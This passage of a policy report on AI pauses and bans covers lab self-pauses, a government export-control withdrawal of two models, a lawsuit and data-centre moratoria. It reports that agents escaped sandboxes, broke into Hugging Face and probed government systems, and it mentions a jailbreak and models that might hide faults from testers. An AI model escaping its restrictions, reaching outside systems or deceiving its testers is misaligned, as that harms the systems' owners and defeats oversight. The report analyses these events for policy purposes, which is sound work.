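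Gould and Bostock point out that none of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In their results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by an average of 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The required wait is probably longer, because the first 14 days each delay superintelligence by 2.6 days and later days have less effect. An agency with the power Amodei describes could set a wait that long, but it would be a much heavier burden than the one he proposes to start with.

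### The case for a full pause

Lifland supports the risk assessments, the tests, the evaluators and giving government the power to block models. But he wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible. He doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI's help. If the work takes many years, the United States cannot do it alone, because its lead over China is much shorter than that. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a slowdown.

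If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei both accept that a determined rival would justify continuing, but they disagree about whether to pause before or after finding out if China is one. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a pause during six months of talks could use up most of it, and China would have a reason to negotiate slowly. However, if making AI safe takes many years, the lead would be too short to protect anyone even without a pause.

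Lifland also doubts that government should decide case by case whether a model's safeguards are good enough. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgement calls. He prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power without having to judge whether a safety argument is sound, although a cap also slows harmless research.

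Olle Häggström, who wants a complete stop, compared Amodei's September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that there might be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the critical level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay, even if all other work stopped during them.

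Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, Amodei's claim that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The objection is fair for superintelligence, where nobody has a track record. It is weaker for present models, and Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of their problems in practice.

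### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra and was pausing some work on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited the early evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for concern. The break-in happened during an exercise in which OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to measure the full extent of their abilities.

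The August pause covered some reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks, according to Axios's report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI used the time to tighten security in its research environments, extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning and work on alignment. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI required stronger safeguards, and it had launched the model by 11 September.

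The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached an outside service. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that an automated monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the company's developer services continued as normal. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

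OpenAI added blocking controls at two separate layers to close the gap. It also abandoned the affected training run, because the agent had broken out even though its training already penalised such behaviour. Stronger controls would have contained that model without correcting its behaviour. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and it resumed on 1 October.

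While training was stopped, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which made it more useful but also raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

| Feature | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
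| Trigger | The July break-in and Astra's hacking abilities | An agent that evaded its restrictions | No incident; Anthropic raised its own standard |
| Scope | Some frontier training | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | Pretraining of one model |
| Repair | Security, monitoring and alignment work | Network controls and a new training run | Protection of weights and better alignment |
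| Resuming | After two weeks | When OpenAI was confident in its safeguards | After at least six weeks, or later if needed |

Customers kept every product they had during both OpenAI pauses, so neither was much like a recall. The September pause was closer to an FDA clinical hold, in which trial participants stop taking the drug, because OpenAI stopped both training its newest models and using them with tools.

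The main difference is that the FDA decides when a clinical hold ends, whereas OpenAI itself found the problem, chose the remedy and decided that the remedy was good enough. OpenAI was more like a drug company that suspends its own trial. Another difference is that people who join a trial agree to take a risk, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI has since made its procedure more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes frontier training without live internet access, a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. That month, OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI still has the authority to stop or resume.

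Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had escaped their test environments, according to 北京商报. The affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

These pauses fully pass the substitution test, because a company that cannot contain its experiments has reason to stop them whatever it believes about the models' aims. But this reasoning supports only short halts, since each one ends when the company has found and repaired the fault.

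### From aircraft to a chain reaction

In June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside experts would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He added that the most powerful systems might one day be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, and would then need stricter measures.

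The waiting period gives testers a chance to find a fault in an AI model before the model helps to build its successors. Withdrawing a faulty model after that may leave the fault in all of them. The aircraft comparison doesn't fit here, because an airliner does not help to design the next airliner, and a regulator can ground one faulty model of aircraft and leave the others flying.

That argument does not require the model to have aims. A contaminated cell culture can likewise contaminate new cultures grown from it without having any. In his control rod analogy, Amodei also treats self-improvement as a process that can run too fast. Even without the takeover claim, a waiting period makes sense for as long as testers need to examine a new model. An agency would need a further reason to extend it to a year or more after the tests had found nothing wrong, such as the possibility that a model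 might hide its faults from testers to pursue its own aims.

The claim of takeover is more prominent in Amodei's September essay than in his June one. He wrote in September that the agents in the July incident had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and had sacrificed themselves for the group. That language suggests a hostile organisation more than a faulty product. Most of his remedies do not depend on the takeover claim, since he had already recommended auditors and tests for ordinary product risks.

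*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises an OpenAI post in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI does not specify the threshold or what would count as passing.

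A limit based on human ability can be justified without the successor framing. People check a model's work partly by understanding it, and they get worse at this as the model surpasses them. A bank would have the same reason to limit its own trading software if it could no longer follow it. The limit still sounds as if it came from the successor framing, because people don't limit other machines, such as cars, for surpassing human ability.

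### The charge of self-interest

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), an article in a conservative American outlet, raises an old suspicion by asking who stands to benefit most from the rules that Amodei proposes. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and investors. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The offering raised $81 billion, more than any before it.

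Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can point out that if every company slows down equally, the leaders stay in front. Competition law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring.

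Several details of Amodei's proposal count against reading it as self-serving. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. A company that wanted shelter from regulation would normally ask for the opposite of both. The waiting period would also restrict the leading companies more than their followers, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. A company six months behind could use its newest model for research immediately.

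Amodei answers the charge mainly by pointing to Anthropic's conduct. He writes that the company has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that other companies copy good practices once job candidates start asking for them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz accepts that this effect exists and that Anthropic sometimes, though not always, does the right thing to its own disadvantage. He objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that this makes its competitors race too.

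Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a voluntary delay has slowed a company's work. Only Anthropic knows whether its next training run would otherwise have been ready in November. Companies also suspend activities for reasons unrelated to safety. In September, for example, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. Evaluators inside the companies could check some of these effects and reasons.

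A rule can be good even if the person proposing it profits from it, so the charge of self-interest does not settle whether government should adopt waiting periods or audits. The charge matters more for the parts of Amodei's position that the public has to take on trust. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible, but that depends on the judgement of a company whose new shareholders could lose a great deal of money if it stopped.

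## Halts under existing law: a model withdrawal, a lawsuit and data-centre moratoria

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, and no legislature has banned superintelligence. But governments and campaigners can try to stop AI work with laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. In July New York stopped issuing permits for large data centres, and in November four nonprofits sued five AI developers under a Californian consumer protection law.

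### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model and its most advanced models at the time. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing security flaws.

Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, in any country, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

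The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department fairly regularly uses them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

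*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds the department cited. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had advised that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export.

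Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to say that Anthropic has released its technology to that person. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. The essay responds that showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it.

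In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But that would justify controlling only the dangerous answers. To justify a complete cut-off, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

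### The stated danger

The two sides disagreed about that. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the researchers had got Fable to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

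Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable took nothing away from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July only that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

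A short halt could still have been reasonable, because officials who hear of a jailbreak cannot know at first whether it unlocks one minor ability or all of them, and a hosted model is easy to switch back on. Anthropic objected less to the officials' power to halt a model than to the standard they applied. It said that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. The 2023 letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" has much the same problem.

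The order easily passes the substitution test, because officials said they feared that people would misuse Fable, not that Fable would pursue aims of its own. It was a nonproliferation measure, meaning a limit on who can obtain a dangerous capability. But nationality was a poor basis for that limit. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and he would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to check passports. Rozenshtein also points out that a control on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not restrict access by nationality.

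### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June the department let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day.

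By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

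Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs and how easily people can find the technique. A regulator could use such a scale to set a threshold for acting, as drug regulators did with estimated deaths per million users. According to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first measure.

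The 1977 suspension of the diabetes drug phenformin was also immediate, but it left doctors and the manufacturer with far more to contest.

| Feature | Phenformin, 1977 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power used | Emergency power over drugs | Export controls |
| Threshold | Imminent hazard to public health | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Evidence | Bans abroad, clinics' decisions, estimated deaths | A reported jailbreak and an unpublished government assessment |
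| Reasons | Public | In a confidential letter that Bloomberg published four days later, without details of the danger |
| Challenge | A hearing after the suspension, and a lawsuit | No hearing, and a lawsuit that ended without a ruling |
| Outcome | The drug stayed off the market | The department lifted the controls after 18 days |

The lawsuit over Fable came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports that the case ended once access returned. No court has therefore decided whether the order was lawful, and the department could send another letter like it. A challenger would again have a hard time, because the export statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules for suing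 a federal agency.

### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. The executive order included an explicit statement that it created no licensing requirement. After the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners on 26 June at the government's request. The government approved a wide launch on 8 July.

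*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, which disagrees with the Center about much else, had already described the executive order as involuntary licensing in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts only after release.

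The best evidence for this criticism is Kessler's own testimony. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that knows this will probably treat a request as an instruction. Yet it cannot look up what the government requires. Officials reportedly finished the details of the scheme in early August but did not publish them, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

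The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Its main fear is favouritism. Under secret rules, it says, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

The evidence that favouritism explains the June order is circumstantial. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order. But the government also delayed OpenAI's model and let Fable return within three weeks. If the government had published its reasons, it would have been much easier to tell whether it was responding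 to a real emergency or acting on a grudge.

### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

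The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The law is deliberately broad. A business practice that breaks another law usually violates this one too. A judge can also forbid a practice that a company has only proposed, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a catastrophe before they sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

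The plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order to stop, rather than compensation. A final injunction normally has no end date, so it would be a ban in this report's sense, but a Californian court can change or lift one if the facts change. An injunction is therefore more flexible than the Sanders and Casar bill, which only a new act of Congress could undo.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It then describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs next raise the possibility that AI could kill everyone on Earth, relying heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders.

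### Executives' warnings as evidence

Courts often exclude statements made out of court, but they generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against that party. The companies would also find it awkward to call these fears absurd. Dario Amodei, for instance, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

Some of the quotations are weak evidence of what today's models are likely to do. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he was not speaking for OpenAI, which was founded that December. Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" dates from 2014. Both statements show what the men believed at the time.

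Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence. Two days before the lawsuit, the company told investors that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, so they word such statements carefully, but they also have a reason to list even very unlikely disasters. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considers the harm possible and very large, but weak evidence of how probable it is.

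Using warnings this way could also leave the public less informed. If a company's candour about danger helps to get it shut down, its lawyers will advise it to be less candid. Disclosure rules would reduce that problem, since a company could not avoid them by keeping quiet.

Without the takeover claim, the plaintiffs could still rely on the break-ins and the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) summarises the suit as a claim about risks to public health and computer systems. Those harms could justify an order to contain agents properly, or to keep a model off the market until it refuses dangerous requests. They are a much weaker reason for stopping all further development, because a judge who accepted all the allegations about the Philadelphia police could still order a narrower remedy. The legal claim is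 about business conduct and does not require AI to have aims, but the case for such a broad remedy depends largely on the fear of extinction.

### The likely defences

The companies will probably begin by disputing the plaintiffs' right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and no superintelligence has yet caused such a loss. The nonprofits may be able to rely on a 2023 decision of California's Supreme Court, which allowed an organisation to sue after it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission. But they would have to show that they spent staff time responding to each practice they want stopped.

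They also need to explain which law the companies are breaking. Breaking into computers is a crime, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent. It is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts on its own. No California statute forbids building superintelligence, so that part of the case has to rely on a more general duty, such as the duty not to create a public nuisance.

The companies can also argue that California's legislature has already decided how to regulate them. A 2025 state law requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it does not ban development. The law is not a complete defence, because a practice is not lawful merely because one statute doesn't prohibit it. But it supports the argument that judges should leave complicated questions of economic policy to legislators. A freeze on frontier AI would be an enormous decision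 for one judge to make, and it would bind only the companies in the case, so developers elsewhere could continue.

No court has ruled on any of this. By 13 November, the day after the filing, no defendant had responded. The companies will probably first argue that the case should be dismissed even if everything the plaintiffs allege is true. If the judge disagrees, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about what the companies know of the dangers. Those documents might matter more than the injunction, which the plaintiffs are unlikely to get in full.

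### Data-centre moratoria

On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large new data centres. According to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026), Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order halts projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity while officials study their effects on the power grid, water, air quality and climate goals. The halt lasts up to a year. Large projects totalling more than 12 gigawatts, including data centres, were waiting to connect to the state's grid.

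The order works through environmental permits and does not affect existing sites (Park, 2026, *New York Becomes First State to Ban New Data Centers*). In June, the legislature had passed its own one-year halt on permits along with measures to protect households, a package that French (2026) calls sweeping in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. That bill was still awaiting Hochul's signature in late July. She also plans to make developers contribute to grid upgrades and to reconsider their tax breaks.

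Maine nearly acted first. In April its legislators approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because they would not exempt a redevelopment project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill. The prospect of jobs therefore counted against the pause, although data centres employ far fewer people once construction ends. Maine did abolish its tax incentives for data centres. Legislators in 14 states have introduced restrictions, but most of those in force are local. Counties and towns use their planning powers to stop issuing permits while they rewrite their land-use rules. Courts have long allowed this. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

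The same objections would apply to an aluminium smelter, since none of them depends on whether the computers inside a data centre can think. In 2022 Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on permits for certain fossil-fuel power plants that mine cryptocurrency, which also did not rest on a fear that the technology would replace humanity. She has also promoted the use of AI in New York's own government.

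Some opponents of superintelligence support these halts for wider reasons. In December 2025, nine months before he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on AI data centres, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with the technology. Other opponents have a tactical reason to join him, since frontier training needs enormous data centres and many local residents are angry about them. But the Statement on Superintelligence does not mention data centres, and MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of activity inside large ones without forbidding their construction.

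Limits on electricity are a crude way to stop superintelligence. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site just under New York's limit could run about 35,000 of them. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, in about eight days. The same limit would stop a larger site that only streamed films. Developers can also build in another state, so a moratorium in New York may move a training run without delaying it much.

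Local opponents of data centres and people who fear superintelligence would want different things before lifting a halt. If a developer paid for its own power plant, recycled its cooling water and lowered its neighbours' electricity bills, that would meet most local objections. Somebody who feared superintelligence would have more reason to worry, because the developer would have a reliable power supply and face less local opposition.

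## The normal-technology view of pauses and bans

Demands to halt AI development usually rest on a theory of what AI might become, although New York could halt data centres without one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual theory is wrong. They consider AI powerful and potentially harmful, but normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it. If they are right, most pauses and bans act at the wrong stage, and some would increase the danger.

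### Intelligence, power and deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as a "separate species" because that picture ranks animals, humans and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, with AI far above humans. They doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on one scale, and they think power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power because of better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they expect it to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks.

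To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to become very capable and also acquire a great deal of power. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can keep power from a capable enough system, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may rise indefinitely, but want to keep the systems from gaining power. Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. An operator can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make it stop safely when something fails, and keep its actions reversible.

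Most of these controls apply once somebody puts a model to use. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long series of steps between a new ability and its effects on society. Companies have to build products, organisations have to adopt them, and people have to change how they work. With electricity, productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Regulators, employers and courts can intervene at every step, whereas a halt to training comes before the first one, when nobody knows which harms to expect.

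The argument works well for harms that need many users, such as job losses, but less well for attacks, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For misuse, they rely on a separate claim, that society can strengthen its defences as attackers' tools improve.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can settle whether it will happen. The paper concludes that governments should fund research on speculative risks before restricting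 anyone's freedom because of them. But the risk from AI also depends on what companies build and how carelessly they build it, which makes it partly like nuclear war. And astronomers could study the asteroid years before it arrived, whereas there might be no decisive evidence that an AI is deceptive until it causes a disaster.

### How a ban could make things worse

If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people who use it for their own ends, from terrorists to companies that exploit their workers. The 2025 essay argues that many measures against superintelligence would increase those dangers because they limit powerful AI to a few companies and governments. That would concentrate wealth and power, and it would make thousands of products depend on the same few models. One flaw could then affect them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside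 researchers could study the models, and defenders might lose tools that determined attackers would build for themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that publishing models openly, which helps people prepare for the risks of AI as a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want policymakers to start with measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. For now, they would also cautiously promote open models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

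The normal-technology objection about concentrated power applies strongly to a licensing system that only rich companies can afford and to a treaty that gives two governments a veto. It hardly applies to the pause proposed in 2023, which would have let OpenAI's rivals catch up, making the market less concentrated.

They also object on principle, writing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is close to the substitution test, but it can't settle every case. Reasonable people also reject the belief that AI is controllable, and they would bear the consequences if governments acted on that belief.

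### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

The 2026 Knight essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor offer three marks by which to recognise an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
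- It bypasses normal government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral powers.

A measure doesn't need all three marks to count as extraordinary, but each additional mark raises the standard of justification. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that precaution is always wrong. They wrote the essay before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and they do not discuss drug approval, the Sanders and Casar bill or MIRI's draft treaty, but the marks can still be applied to these cases.

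| Measure | Anticipated harm? | Burden on people not responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA withdrawal of a drug after a trial shows harm | No | No | No |
| Approval of drugs before sale | Yes | No | No |
| June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, set by law | Mostly | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Mostly | Partly | No |
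| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The drug withdrawal is the clearest normal case because trial patients were harmed, the maker bears the burden and the law guarantees a hearing. The June withdrawal is at the other extreme. Officials acted on a jailbreak rather than a known attack, and every user lost access. The Commerce Department could cite legal authority but allowed no hearing.

Approval before sale fits this view less easily. It keeps a new pill off the market even if the pill has harmed nobody. This is clearly precaution, yet few people consider it extraordinary. The 2025 essay itself cites the FDA's supervision of medical devices as one of the limits that already keep AI from spreading too fast in dangerous settings.

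Part of the explanation is that the rule followed a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required proof that new drugs were safe. The harm from any particular new drug is only anticipated, but the disaster had demonstrated the harm that untested drugs do as a class. Whether a measure counts as precautionary therefore depends on how broadly the class is defined. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a waiting period for new frontier models could be justified on the same kind of basis as drug approval. That justification would extend to a ban on superintelligence only if today's agents belong to the same class as superintelligence, which nobody has built.

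Whether the mark about responsibility applies to a halt depends on which harm the halt is meant to prevent. If a terrorist misuses a model, the developer is at most indirectly responsible. If the model escapes during a test, the developer is the obvious party to blame, and Narayanan and Kapoor now say that companies should be liable for what their agents do. A halt meant to prevent escapes therefore has fewer marks than the same halt meant to prevent misuse.

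A bill from the summer of 2026 shows the same thing. It would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down an AI model during a loss of control, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. If officials use this power only once a model is out of control, it has almost none of the marks. Even so, the head of Hugging Face stopped short of supporting the bill and instead asked for mandatory public reporting of attacks by rogue AI models.

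The marks test a rule's legitimacy better than its severity. None of them measures how much a rule forbids, how long it lasts or whether anyone can undo it. By these marks, the June order, which lasted 18 days, is more extraordinary than a bill that would permanently ban a technology and imprison people for up to 20 years, because Congress would have debated and passed the bill.

Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that a precautionary measure is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative would address the same risk. Drug approval is easy to justify because nothing else protects a patient who has already swallowed a poisonous pill. A permanent ban on superintelligence is extraordinary if society could protect itself in other ways. The availability of alternatives therefore matters more than how many marks of an extraordinary measure a policy has, and they think good alternatives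 exist.

### Uranium, chips and open models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2026 essay that nonproliferation is brittle. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked tolerably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent for AI. The main techniques are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those that anyone can obtain. If nonproliferation then fails, perhaps because somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, a society that relied on it will have built few other defences.

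They also expect the restrictions to grow. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to limit open models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to specify where the restrictions would stop. As a warning, they cite the American government's attempt to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s. The government investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and later officials undid most of the controls, and encryption now protects online banking. They concede in the same essay that people have accepted some expansions of state power, such as the growth of FBI surveillance after dynamite bombings.

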